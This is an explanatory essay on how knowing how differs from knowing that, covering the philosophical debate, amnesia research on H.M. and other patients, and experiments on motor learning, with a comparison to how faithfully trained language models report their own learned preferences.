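# Dissociations between procedural and declarative knowledge in humans and trained models

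## What is the difference between knowing how and knowing that, and what is a dissociation?

Knowing how to do something, such as swim or play chess, seems different from knowing that something is the case, such as that Ithaca is in New York State. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how is a form of knowing that. Psychologists make a related distinction between procedural knowledge, which shows in what a person does, and declarative knowledge, which the person can put into words. Most people who have one also have a good deal of the other. Sometimes one is present without the other, which psychologists call a dissociation.

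The best-known human case is H.M., who could form almost no new memories of facts or events after a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes in 1953 to control his epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. In a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2013), she recalls that he learned the skill at a normal rate, but on the last trial did not know he had ever done the task before.

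A case from machine learning looks similar. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to choose between products according to hidden preferences. Partway through training, its choices followed those preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but its statements about how it weighed the products' features matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Most of that gap closed with further training.

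Comparing humans with trained models requires some care with terms, because philosophers and psychologists have distinguished doing from saying in different ways, and machine-learning researchers use their own vocabulary.

### Know-how and knowledge of facts

The modern debate starts with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. He held that knowing how to do something (know-how) and knowing that something is the case (knowledge-that, or propositional knowledge) are different kinds of knowledge. Philosophers now call this position anti-intellectualism.

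The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains that part of Ryle's case rests on how people learn. No list of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard them. A teacher can pass on a fact in a moment, but a skill takes practice and comes in degrees. Ryle also argued that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress.

Ryle thought know-how involved more than the ability to perform. In his example, someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch shows it by tying one, but also by correcting his own mistakes, teaching pupils, criticising clumsy attempts and imagining the knot tied correctly. By Ryle's standard, someone who performs well but can do none of these other things shows only some of the usual signs of know-how.

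Reliable success is not enough for knowing how, either. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagines Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Whenever she smokes, she taps on the cigarette pack without noticing. Joe does not mind the smoke but cannot stand the tapping. Susie succeeds every time she tries, yet she does not know how to annoy Joe, and a natural explanation is that the tapping that annoys him is unintentional. Philosophers also argue about the reverse case, in which someone may know how to do something but be unable to do it. Many would say that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play.

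Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked in a paper of 2001. Intellectualism is the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge, and their version of it runs roughly as follows:

> A person S knows how to do something if and only if, for some way *w* of doing it, S knows that *w* is a way for S to do it.

Stanley and Williamson argued, largely from grammar, that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. If Mary knows where her piano is, who can play it, or what to do in an emergency, she knows the answer to a question, and that answer is a proposition. "Mary knows how to play the piano" seems to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question of how she could play it. On their view, one answer is enough, so Mary knows how to make pasta if she knows a single recipe.

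Beginners pose an obvious difficulty for intellectualism. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner then knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she would still sink. Intellectualists usually reply that, to know how to swim, she must know the way under a "practical mode of presentation", thinking of it as someone who can carry it out does rather than as a spectator does. Critics find the phrase obscure or suspect that it brings know-how back in under another name. Carlotta Pavese, who defends a version of intellectualism, models practical representation on a computer program. On her account, representing a task practically means breaking it into steps so small that the system can already execute each of them.

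With that addition, the two camps are closer than their labels suggest, because the intellectualist now also denies that the beginner has know-how. Brandt (2025), in *Ryle vs. intellectualism*, argues on other grounds that the contrast between Ryle and his critics is less clear than people commonly assume. He criticizes Stanley and Williamson for not giving a clear and meaningful account of know-how.

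### Declarative and procedural memory

Psychologists arrived at their own distinction by studying amnesia, meaning here a severe loss of the ability to form new memories of facts and events. It usually follows damage to the medial temporal lobes, the inner parts of the temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus. Memory for facts and events is called declarative memory, and researchers usually test it by asking people to recall or recognize something. Procedural memory improves a person's performance without requiring them to recall how they acquired it. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire proposed the division in 1980, after finding that amnesic patients lose only declarative memory.

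Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, describes how one event can leave both kinds of memory. A child knocked down by a large dog may remember the incident and also develop a lasting fear of dogs. The adult experiences that fear as a personality trait, not as a memory. In Squire's account, declarative memory shows up in recollection, while nondeclarative memory, a broader category than procedural memory, shows up in performance.

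Nondeclarative memory is whatever is left once declarative memory is set aside, so its members need not have much in common. The list in *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015) includes habits, skills, simple forms of conditioning, and priming, which is the easier processing of something recently encountered. Different parts of the brain support them. Habit learning depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, while a conditioned eyeblink depends on the cerebellum and learned fear on the amygdala. Squire's *Memory systems of the brain* (2004) had already described how research after 1980 moved from a simple two-way split towards several separate systems.

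Squire's classification is separate from Ryle's distinction. It sorts memories by how they are expressed and which brain structures they need. The philosophers ask what state a person is in when they know how to swim, and in particular whether that state is knowledge of a fact. The categories don't match exactly. A fear of dogs is nondeclarative, but it is not know-how. A cook who can make a dish only by recalling the recipe has a kind of know-how that depends on declarative memory.

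Much of the dispute is about whether, for skills, the distinction between knowing how and knowing that matches the one between procedural and declarative knowledge. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they match only if people can always consciously represent what they know as a fact. Anyone who accepts that people can always do this can argue that a skill its owner cannot put into words is not knowledge of facts. Intellectualists reject that assumption. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who cannot describe his style but can act it out and say that this is how he fights left-handers. The boxer seems to know a fact about his way of fighting, even though he can only point to it.

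Researchers have often treated the distinction between knowing how and knowing that as the same as the one between procedural and declarative memory. Cohen and Squire appealed to Ryle in 1980, and *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* (January 2026) still describes nondeclarative memory in passing as the memory of "how to do" things. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, partly blame the fame of H.M. They say Milner's result is important but has also "done great harm", because it encouraged people to equate declarative memory with knowledge and procedural memory with skill.

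### Single and double dissociations

A dissociation is a case in which one ability is poor or absent while another is intact. H.M. could not remember his practice sessions, but he still improved from them. A double dissociation is a pair of cases with opposite patterns. The scores below are invented and are percentages of what healthy people of the same age achieve.

| Invented scores | Remembering the practice sessions | Improving at the task |
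|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15 | 95 |
| Patient B | 95 | 15 |

Patient A alone is a single dissociation, which is not enough to show that remembering and improving depend on different systems in the brain. Remembering the sessions may simply be the harder test. Suppose a healthy brain has 100 units of a resource that both tests draw on, and that normal remembering takes 80 units and normal improvement takes 40. An injury that leaves Patient A with 50 units will badly impair her remembering but leave her improvement normal. In this example she has one damaged system, and the easier test is not sensitive enough to reveal the damage.

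Patient B is why psychologists value double dissociations. If remembering and improving drew on a single resource, he would need at least 80 units left to remember normally but fewer than 40 to fail at improving, which is impossible. Making improvement the harder test would explain Patient B but not Patient A. A single resource therefore cannot produce both rows of the table, as long as having more of it never makes anyone perform worse.

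Squire describes a real example in rats. One group had damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus with other regions, and another had damage to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum. Both groups did a task that appeared to test declarative memory and a task that appeared to test habit. The rats with fornix damage did badly only on the memory task, and those with caudate damage did badly only on the habit task. A comparison of human patients gave a similar result. Amnesic patients learned a habit task but remembered little of the training, while people with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, remembered the training but failed to learn the task. The task was to learn to classify cues and required no skilled movement, so the motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease are not an obvious explanation for their failure.

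A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource as the whole explanation, but the two tasks may still have a great deal in common, even if each also needs something of its own. Both patients in the table, for instance, have to understand what the experimenter wants from them. We also can't tell from the scores alone whether what Patient A has kept counts as know-how.

### Weights, context, policies and self-reports

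A language model is a program that receives text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that step. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is processing, including the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. Nothing carries over from one context to the next unless a person or the surrounding software copies it.

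Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It changes the model's weights or adds a small number of new ones. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 5,000 choices, fifty by each of a hundred imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent had a randomly drawn number between −100 and +100 for each of five features, such as floor area or ceiling height, and always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples included the choices but not the numbers. Plunkett and colleagues call these numbers "attribute weights", but they describe an agent's preferences and are not weights of the network.

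In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the right answer, so a model may acquire habits that no training example displayed. Findings about fine-tuning on examples need not carry over to reinforcement learning. All the models in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) acquired their behaviour through fine-tuning on examples, and the paper notes that behaviours relevant to safety can also emerge through reinforcement learning.

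A trained model's policy is its mapping from situations to actions, whichever method produced it. For a language model, the situation is the context and the action is the text it outputs. A model that has learned Macbeth's policy will pick a condo from any pair, and it may do so even if it cannot correctly say what Macbeth likes.

A self-report is what a model or a person says about its own behaviour, preferences or methods. Researchers obtain one by asking. In one of the prompts that Atkinson and colleagues used, the model had to choose between two hotels on behalf of Prometheus and answer with a single letter. They then asked how heavily it had weighted each of five features, including noise and distance from the city centre, on a scale from −100 to 100. They asked this in a separate context, so the model could not work out the numbers by rereading its earlier choices.

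A self-report is faithful if it matches the behaviour or process it describes, and grounded if the same internal state causes both the behaviour and the report. A report can be faithful without being grounded. Suppose a model chooses quiet hotels, but reports this preference only because most writing about hotels favours quiet. Random preferences make such a coincidence less likely, because they are as likely to favour noise as quiet. Privileged access is a stronger notion, and means self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same public information would lack. When applied to models, words like "choose" and "report" describe outputs and imply nothing about experience.

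With models too, a gap between two scores may arise because one test is harder than the other. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four families of models to choose between two options, for example two drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and to name the attribute that mattered most. They fitted a regression, a statistical summary of how each attribute affected the choices, and tried it on new problems. It predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one the regression identified as decisive only 61.0% of the time. However, the lower figure is further above chance, because a random guess would be right half the time about the choice and a quarter of the time about the attribute. Some of the mismatches may also be errors of the regression, which Freedman and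 Toni do not treat as the truth about what drove a choice. They conclude that the models have limited verbal access to what drives their decisions. The figures are compatible with that, but they fall well short of the pattern in H.M., who learned at a normal rate and did not remember practising.

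## What can people with amnesia learn without remembering it?

H.M. (Henry Molaison) had epileptic attacks for 17 years before his operation. He was having more than 50 major convulsions a year and many small attacks every day, despite near-toxic doses of medication. Doctors could not find where in his brain the seizures began. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin calls the operation experimental in *The Nature of Amnesia* (2013).

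H.M.'s major convulsions became rare, about one every two or three years. But *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) also reported a grave and "totally unexpected" loss of memory. He no longer recognized the hospital staff, could not find his way to the bathroom, and seemed to recall nothing of his days on the ward.

### H.M. after the operation

*Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) described H.M.'s condition 14 years after his operation. His IQ had risen from 104 shortly before the operation to 118 in 1962, perhaps because he was having fewer small seizures, but he scored only 64 on a memory scale with an average of 100. He could still repeat six digits straight after hearing them, but he rarely retained information once something else took his attention.

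H.M. told researchers that "every day is alone in itself". After his father died, he worked on weekdays at a rehabilitation centre, where one of his tasks was mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames. Six months later he could not describe the job, the building or the route there.

He could also do a task well and then misdescribe how he had done it. In a card-sorting test, he had to work out from the examiner's responses whether to sort by colour, form or number, and the correct rule changed without warning. In 1962 he completed all six stages without difficulty, but at the end he thought he had used the same rule throughout. Milner and her colleagues suspected that amnesia had helped him, because he quickly forgot a rule that no longer worked.

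### Mirror drawing

Milner gave H.M. the mirror-drawing task seven years after his operation and published the result in 1962. H.M. had to keep his pencil line between the two outlines of a star. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* (2026) explains that beginners find changes of direction especially hard because the correct movement conflicts with well-practised habits. Researchers usually record the time taken and how often the line crosses a border of the star.

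H.M. traced the star faster and with fewer errors as he practiced, both within each day and across three days, though the task did not feel familiar to him. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Memory* and De Brigard's *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (2019) both report this improvement over three days, but the first gives 30 trials and the second gives 39.

Milner's experiment showed that H.M. could learn the skill, but it is weaker support for her later remark that he learned it at a normal rate, because she reported no scores from healthy people for comparison. John Gabrieli and colleagues retested him decades later and found that he had fully retained the skill after a break of nearly a year.

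Recent work on movement has made H.M.'s success harder to explain. When a movement misses its target, people automatically adjust the next one. In a mirror this can increase the error. If the hand lands to the left of the target but appears to land to the right, the automatic adjustment pushes it further left. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (2021) raises the question of how H.M. mastered a mirror task if this process works against success and he could not rely on conscious strategies. In its experiment, healthy people practised a mirror-reversed task for several days. On average the unhelpful adjustment slowly shrank, though people differed a great deal.

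H.M. may have used some other form of unconscious learning, or he may have worked out what to do afresh on each trial, since he could keep a thought in mind that long. The second explanation would account for how he managed the task, but not for why he improved from day to day.

### Rotary pursuit, bimanual tracking and tapping

Corkin (1968) tested H.M. on three more motor tasks. In rotary pursuit, he tried to keep a metal stylus on a target point on a spinning disc. In bimanual tracking, he held a stylus in each hand and tried to follow two tracks on discs that turned in opposite directions. In tapping, he touched the sectors of a circle in a four-step order as fast as he could.

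Writers often cite Corkin's study as evidence that H.M. learned all three skills it tested. De Brigard re-examined the data and found more mixed results.

| Task | Healthy people | H.M. |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary pursuit (time on target) | Improved steadily and were close to the best possible score by session 7 | Improved until session 4, then levelled off at about half their score |
| Bimanual tracking (time on target, fastest speed) | Close to the best possible score by session 7 | Started much lower, improved erratically and never reached that level |
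| Tapping | Improved from test to retest | Slower, especially with both hands, but improved by a comparable amount |

H.M. and healthy people also differed in how often the stylus touched the target. In rotary pursuit, healthy people began with many brief contacts and learned to make fewer, longer ones, while H.M. showed the opposite trend. De Brigard treats this as a sign that he was not learning what they learned, but admits that it is unclear which pattern counts as better performance. The two trends could be stages of the same improvement, since someone who is hardly ever on target gets better first by touching it more often and only later by staying on it longer. In bimanual tracking, however, H.M.'s number of contacts barely changed, although he and the healthy group started at almost the same level.

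De Brigard gives three reasons to doubt the usual explanation for H.M.'s poor scores, which is that years of anti-epileptic medication had made him slow. Studies disagree about whether such drugs impair movement in the long run. H.M. was sometimes as quick as healthy people, and a few of them tapped more slowly than he did. He also did worse than they did on measures other than speed.

The first of these objections is the weakest, because there is direct evidence about H.M. himself. Doctors who examined him between 1953 and 1968 found mildly impaired coordination and strength in his arms and greater impairment in his legs. Nearly all of them thought these problems might have predated the operation. Researchers later found that his cerebellum, which helps control movement, had shrunk considerably, a known side effect of the anti-epileptic drug phenytoin. Other amnesic patients do not usually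 have this damage. It could have capped his performance on rotary pursuit, even if his capacity to learn was intact.

Corkin suggested another explanation in 1968. H.M. did not recognize the apparatus from one day to the next and could not remember his earlier scores, so he had little reason to try to beat them. She also thought he might have trouble anticipating irregular movements of the target, and later wrote that such anticipation may need declarative memory. If she was right, his amnesia limited his motor learning.

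He had both amnesia and a damaged cerebellum, so his scores alone cannot show how much each affected his performance. Amnesic patients without his motor problems provide a better test.

### Motor learning in other amnesic patients

Tranel, Damasio and colleagues (1994) compared 28 amnesic patients with 66 healthy people on the rotary pursuit task. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the inner temporal lobes and 13 to the basal forebrain, a region near the front of the brain that is also important for memory. All 28 learned the task normally. They studied one patient, Boswell, in more detail. His brain damage covered all the regions H.M. had lost and extended well beyond them, and his impairment in learning facts and events was among the most severe on record. He still acquired and retained motor skills as well as matched healthy controls did.

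These results suggest that H.M.'s early plateau was peculiar to him and not a general effect of amnesia. De Brigard gives them little weight because only three of the patients had damage to the hippocampus on both sides. He adds that the paper does not say how extensive this damage was, and that it averages these patients' scores with those of others. He also says that it reports no control data, although its abstract gives the size of the healthy group and describes the patients' learning as normal. His point about the averages matters more, since a group average could hide a few poor learners. But that would be less likely if all 28 patients learned normally, as the abstract states.

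He also lists studies in which amnesic patients did less well:

- In a study of a novel arithmetic skill, only one of two patients improved.
- In 1986, Elizabeth Glisky and colleagues taught four people with memory problems some very simple computer programming. All of them learned, but they took much longer than healthy people, made more mistakes and needed constant reminders.
- In 2017, Juliane Döhring and colleagues tested 16 patients during an attack of transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of memory that lasts about a day. The patients did worse than healthy people on a finger-tapping task. They performed normally when the researchers tested them again weeks later.

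Döhring's result is the hardest to reconcile with the standard view, because tapping is a simple motor task and the patients had damage in only one part of the hippocampus. Their recovery weeks later also makes it unlikely that they were simply worse at tapping than other people. However, distress or confusion during an attack may have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to memory. Programming is a less direct test, because a programmer has to know what the commands mean, which is factual knowledge.

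### Mirror reading, and "knowing how" and "knowing that"

Neal Cohen and Larry Squire extended the finding beyond motor skills in 1980. They asked amnesic patients to read words printed in mirror-reversed type, which is slow and difficult at first. Patients learned to read it as well as healthy people when the words were new each time. Getting faster at new words requires a general skill, because readers cannot rely on remembering those particular words.

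The patients had become amnesic for different reasons, including brain injury, Korsakoff syndrome (a disorder linked to heavy drinking) and electroconvulsive therapy. This variety made it unlikely that the preserved learning was peculiar to H.M.'s operation. De Brigard gives the number of patients as eight in one passage and 14 in another.

Cohen and Squire wrote that their result was evidence that the old distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that" is "honored by the nervous system". The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that patients who are bad at remembering facts and events can be good at learning to read reversed words. Since this is only a single dissociation, it doesn't show that the two abilities depend on separate systems.

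Some evidence also suggested that preserved learning could be partial. Milner, Corkin and Teuber showed H.M. sketchy drawings of objects and animals, then progressively more complete versions until he could name them all. An hour later they repeated the test without warning. He did not remember taking it, but his errors fell from 21 to 11, a drop of 48%. Ten healthy men of about his age reduced their errors by an average of 77.6%, and each improved more than H.M. did. This may be because healthy people could remember the objects' names and try them out on the sketches. The researchers did not know whether people without that help would have done any better than H.M.

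### The weather-prediction task

Squire's double dissociation between amnesia and Parkinson's disease comes from a 1996 study he published with Barbara Knowlton and Jennifer Mangels. Participants saw cards with geometric shapes, guessed whether the cards meant rain or sunshine, and then found out whether they were right. Each card made one kind of weather more likely but did not guarantee it, so remembering a single earlier trial was of little use. People improve at the task gradually, from the feedback.

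The amnesic patients learned to predict the weather but recognized little of what they had seen, and the Parkinson's patients showed the opposite pattern. In the serial reaction time task, people press the key that matches the position of a light or shape on a screen. The positions follow a repeating sequence, and people get faster even if they never notice the repetition. Amnesic patients usually learn this task normally too, but people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, both of which affect the striatum, have marked difficulty. A patient known as M.S., who had part of the right visual cortex surgically removed, had normal memory on standard tests but, unlike amnesic patients, did not benefit from having recently seen a word.

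The weather-prediction result depends on the details of the task, however. In 2013 Karin Foerde and colleagues found that amnesic patients failed at this kind of learning when feedback came after several seconds instead of one. Anna Schapiro and colleagues reported in 2014 that changing the regularities in the material could also impair learning. A plausible explanation for the effect of delay is that the hippocampus helps connect a guess with a later outcome even in habit learning, since a few seconds' delay does not turn a habit into a memory of facts.

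Brain scans of healthy people also show activity in the hippocampus while they learn movement sequences. But a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it, so this is weaker evidence against separate systems than the studies of feedback delay, in which patients who lacked the region could no longer learn.

### The stylus maze

H.M.'s clearest failure came in 1960, on a maze made of metal bolt-heads set into a wooden board. He had to find a hidden route from one corner to the other by touching one bolt at a time with a stylus, and a loud click signaled each error. Healthy people learned the route in about 17 trials and made around 92 errors. H.M. did 215 trials over three days and made 2,877 errors, more than 13 per trial, without any improvement.

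In 1966 Milner and colleagues covered most of a maze board to see whether the amnesic patient H.M. could learn a shorter route. The original route had 28 points at which he had to choose a direction. When they cut these to eight, he showed little sign of learning in 125 trials. They then shortened the route until it fit easily within immediate memory, and he needed 155 trials to complete it three times in a row without a mistake.

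He did keep some of what he had learned. When the researchers retested him on the short maze at intervals of up to six days, he relearned it much faster than he had first learned it, though he made errors on every retest. This did not help him on the slightly longer maze, where he made no progress in another 25 trials.

De Brigard counts the maze as a skill that H.M. failed to learn, so he treats it, like rotary pursuit, as evidence against the claim that amnesia spares skills. An obvious reply is that the maze tests memory for a route rather than skill. De Brigard objects that this kind of reply lets researchers decide which tasks are skills after seeing which ones amnesic patients can learn.

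The maze is a poor example of that problem. In 1968, Milner and her colleagues already described it as a sensitive test for memory disorders and attributed H.M.'s failure to the length of the sequence. Corkin's results with a similar maze, which H.M. explored by touch behind a curtain, support their interpretation. Over 80 trials in eight days, his errors did not fall, but he completed the maze faster. He apparently got better at moving the stylus without learning anything about where to move it. De Brigard cites this task among H.M.'s failures and does not mention the improvement in speed.

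His objection is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move rings between pegs one at a time. Researchers had long treated it as a task that amnesic patients could learn without declarative memory, but in 2001 Yaoda Xu and Corkin found that H.M. and another severely amnesic patient could not learn it. Psychologists can say after the fact that the puzzle must have needed declarative memory all along, but each correction of this kind makes the claim that amnesia spares skills harder to test. Corkin thought that different motor skills may depend on different circuits, so a patient who can learn one may not be able to learn another.

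### What H.M. learned about the world

H.M. also learned some facts after his operation, contrary to the simplest version of his story. In 1968 the researchers showed him a half-dollar coin, and he correctly said that the portrait was of President Kennedy and that Kennedy had been assassinated, which happened ten years after H.M.'s surgery. He could not name the suspected killer or Kennedy's successor, but he correctly reasoned that the successor "must have been the vice-president, because that's the law". He could also draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow his family had moved into five years after the operation.

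Gail O'Kane, Elizabeth Kensinger and Corkin tested this kind of knowledge systematically in 2004. They showed H.M. pairs of names and asked him which one belonged to a famous person. He chose correctly for 92% of people who were famous before his 1953 operation and 88% of those who became famous afterwards. Guessing would have given 50%. A famous name might only have seemed familiar, so they also asked him why the person was famous. He gave precise information about 12 people who had become famous after the operation and vaguer information about a handful of others.

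De Brigard concludes that H.M. could form new declarative memories, and that philosophers who rely on the opposite claim are mistaken. The evidence supports this, but it does not show that H.M. learned facts as easily as skills. He had decades of television, newspapers and conversation from which to learn what he knew about celebrities, whereas he improved at mirror drawing within three days. Corkin's group thought he learned new facts mainly when he could connect them to something he already knew.

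Another possibility is that H.M. still had some of the relevant tissue. Milner and colleagues suggested in 1968 that an incomplete removal might explain his slight learning on tasks such as the short maze, and brain scans in the 1990s showed that Scoville had removed less than he thought. H.M.'s case therefore can't show how many facts a person could learn with no working hippocampus or surrounding cortex.

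People who suffered hippocampal damage as children show a sharper split between memory for facts and memory for events. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described Beth, who was injured at birth, Jon, injured at four, and Kate, injured at nine. All three did very poorly on tests of memory for events, but their general knowledge was largely normal and they completed school. Declarative memory may therefore not be a single ability either. This matters for the philosophical argument because a person can have a great deal of propositional knowledge without remembering how they came by it.

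H.M. even remembered a little about the experiments. Before some sessions, Corkin let him look at the rotary pursuit and bimanual tracking equipment and asked him to describe the task. For rotary pursuit, he consistently said he had to touch the target with the stylus, though he thought this was meant to stop the disc from turning. He once added that he was not supposed to touch a spring on the stylus, a rule the researchers had reminded him of several times. From the third session onwards, he described bimanual tracking accurately.

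Corkin called these fragments "testing habits". They were correct information about what to do, not memories of practising, and they may have helped his performance. The researchers also explained the tasks to him each time, which is central to the argument of *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*.

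## Do amnesic patients acquire a skill, or only part of one?

H.M. never remembered the mirror-drawing task, so someone had to explain it to him at every session, according to a caption in a Macmillan textbook. Stanley and Krakauer base their argument in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* on this detail. They argue that the explanation gave H.M. knowledge that he then used, and that his later forgetting this does not show he could have done the task without it. They add that amnesic patients in later studies also could not perform the tasks unless researchers instructed them each day. They conclude that H.M. was "not capable of acquiring motor skills" and that he improved only one component of a skill.

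### Choosing an action and carrying it out

Stanley and Krakauer divide a motor skill into two components, action selection and motor acuity. Action selection means choosing what to do, and they think it depends on knowledge of facts. Motor acuity is the precision with which someone carries out the chosen action. Lior Shmuelof and colleagues introduced the term to describe how movements become smoother and less variable with practice. A tennis player who switches to a drop shot because of where her opponent is standing is selecting an action. If practice makes her drop shots land closer to where she intends, her acuity has improved.

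Stanley and Krakauer compare motor acuity to perception. With training, people get better at judging the orientation of lines at the edge of their vision, and they can improve at detecting motion even when the training displays are too faint to notice. Stanley and Krakauer do not count these improvements as skills, because people do not judge orientation intentionally in the way they serve a ball.

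Stanley and Krakauer hold that a skilled person must have trained enough to be better than a beginner. For skills that people exercise intentionally, the person must also know what to do to start. An archer, for example, knows that she can begin to shoot by fitting an arrow to the bow. They think this knowledge explains why skilled people can make mistakes on purpose, an ability Aristotle treated as a mark of skill. Ryle's example was a clown who trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but deliberately and at the right moment.

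Mirror drawing shows how hard the two components can be to separate. H.M. had to know that the task was to trace the star without crossing its borders. He also had to choose which way to move the pencil, since a line that seemed to run away from him in the mirror could really run towards him, and he had to keep the pencil steady. The instructions presumably gave him the goal and left him to work out the directions. Either better choices of direction or a steadier hand would make him faster and reduce his errors, so Milner's scores cannot show that he gained only acuity.

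### Roy and Park's novel tools

A better test would score knowledge of a task separately from speed at it. Shumita Roy and Norman Park did this in *Dissociating the memory systems mediating complex tool knowledge and skills* (2010), the study Stanley and Krakauer rely on most. Roy and Park built 15 tools from K'NEX, a children's construction toy, with each tool working on its own object. One guided a small plastic wheel down a curved path. People could not tell from a tool's appearance what it was for or how to hold it.

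This study had only one amnesic patient, a man known as D.A. with extensive damage to the hippocampus on both sides, although Stanley and Krakauer write about "amnesic patients". Roy's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Declarative and Procedural Memory Processes Underlying Acquisition of Tool-Related Knowledge* (2014), describes what he did. He and a group of healthy people of similar age trained with the tools in three sessions, the second three days after the first and the third three weeks after the second. The researchers timed them during training. They also asked them to recall facts about each tool, such as its function and colour, and to show how to hold it and how to use it.

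D.A. got faster at the same rate as the healthy people and kept his speed over the three weeks. But he was severely impaired at recalling facts about the tools and at showing how to hold and use them. His execution had improved, but he had to be shown again what to do, as Stanley and Krakauer's account would lead us to expect.

However, D.A. was much better at showing how to use the tools when the experimenter put the wheel, or whichever object the tool acted on, in its starting position. Afterwards he could also recall more about what the tools were for. Stanley and Krakauer do not discuss this result, which fits their account less well. The experimenter had only moved an object into place, and greater precision would not have helped D.A. until he had picked the right action.

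The patient might have worked out the action on the spot. In a commentary on *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects*, a later study by Roy and Park, Osiurak and colleagues argue that human tool use may depend mainly on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how a tool could be used. Roy and Park (2018) reply in *Response* that people could neither use the tools correctly nor describe their function before seeing a demonstration. This answers the objection only in part, because in the version of the test that Roy describes in her thesis, the object lay to one side and people had to position it themselves. Their failure does not show how well a newcomer would do with the object already in place.

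Roy later gave a similar test to 18 people with mild Parkinson's disease and 18 healthy people. The results were close to the opposite of D.A.'s.

| | D.A. | People with Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Getting faster during training | Normal | Normal |
| Staying faster after three weeks | Normal | Impaired |
| Recalling facts about the tools | Severely impaired | Normal |
| Showing how to hold the tools | Severely impaired | Normal |
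| Showing how to use the tools | Severely impaired without a cue | Normal within a session, but they lost proficiency over three weeks |

The people with Parkinson's disease were slower than the healthy group overall, but that would not explain why they improved within a session and then lost the improvement. The evidence from D.A. is weaker because he is one person and, as Roy points out, he does unexpectedly well on other tasks thought to depend on the hippocampus.

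An experiment with healthy young adults makes it less likely that this pattern was peculiar to one amnesic patient. When the participants trained while also doing a listening task, they later remembered less about the tools and held and used them less accurately, but they still got faster at the normal rate.

Stanley and Krakauer disagree with Roy and Park about what "motor skill" should mean. Roy and Park use the term for the part of tool use D.A. kept, and say that using a tool well may need both declarative and procedural memory. Stanley and Krakauer object that using a tool is a standard example of a motor skill, so the term should cover the whole performance. The two pairs agree about what D.A. kept and lost, and his scores cannot settle which usage is right. Stanley and Krakauer's usage is closer to ordinary speech, since we would not usually call someone skilled with a tool if he could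 not show how to hold it.

### When the right strategy stops working

Stanley and Krakauer also cite an experiment on healthy people in which deliberate choice and automatic adjustment came into conflict. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006), 18 people turned their wrists to move a cursor towards eight targets, spaced 45° apart in a ring on a screen. After they had practised normally, the computer rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise, so anyone who aimed straight at a target missed it by 45°.

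After one group made two such misses, the researchers told them exactly what was wrong and how to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise. The group's errors immediately fell to almost zero. But as they continued, the cursor drifted away from the target they were trying to hit and towards the one they were aiming at.

Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift as follows:

1. A person aims at the neighbouring target, and the motor system predicts that the cursor will go there.
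2. The cursor goes 45° to one side instead. This is where the person wants it, but it does not match the prediction.
3. The motor system treats the mismatch as an error and turns the next movement slightly further clockwise.
4. The cursor therefore lands a little closer to the neighbouring target each time, and the person misses the real one by more and more.

Several checks support this explanation. When the researchers told participants to drop the strategy and aim directly at the target, with the rotation still on, participants missed by only 19° on average, so their movements had adapted to part of the rotation. They kept making errors after the researchers switched the rotation off and told them so. Aiming at a neighbouring target without any rotation did not cause such errors. A second group, who had no strategy, adapted at about the same rate over the first 24 movements. In interviews,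 everyone in the strategy group said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none realized that they were becoming more accurate towards the neighbouring target.

A single flick of the wrist therefore depended on both a deliberate choice of where to aim and an unconscious adjustment of the resulting movement. Knowing where to aim did not stop the adjustment, even when the adjustment undid what people were trying to do.

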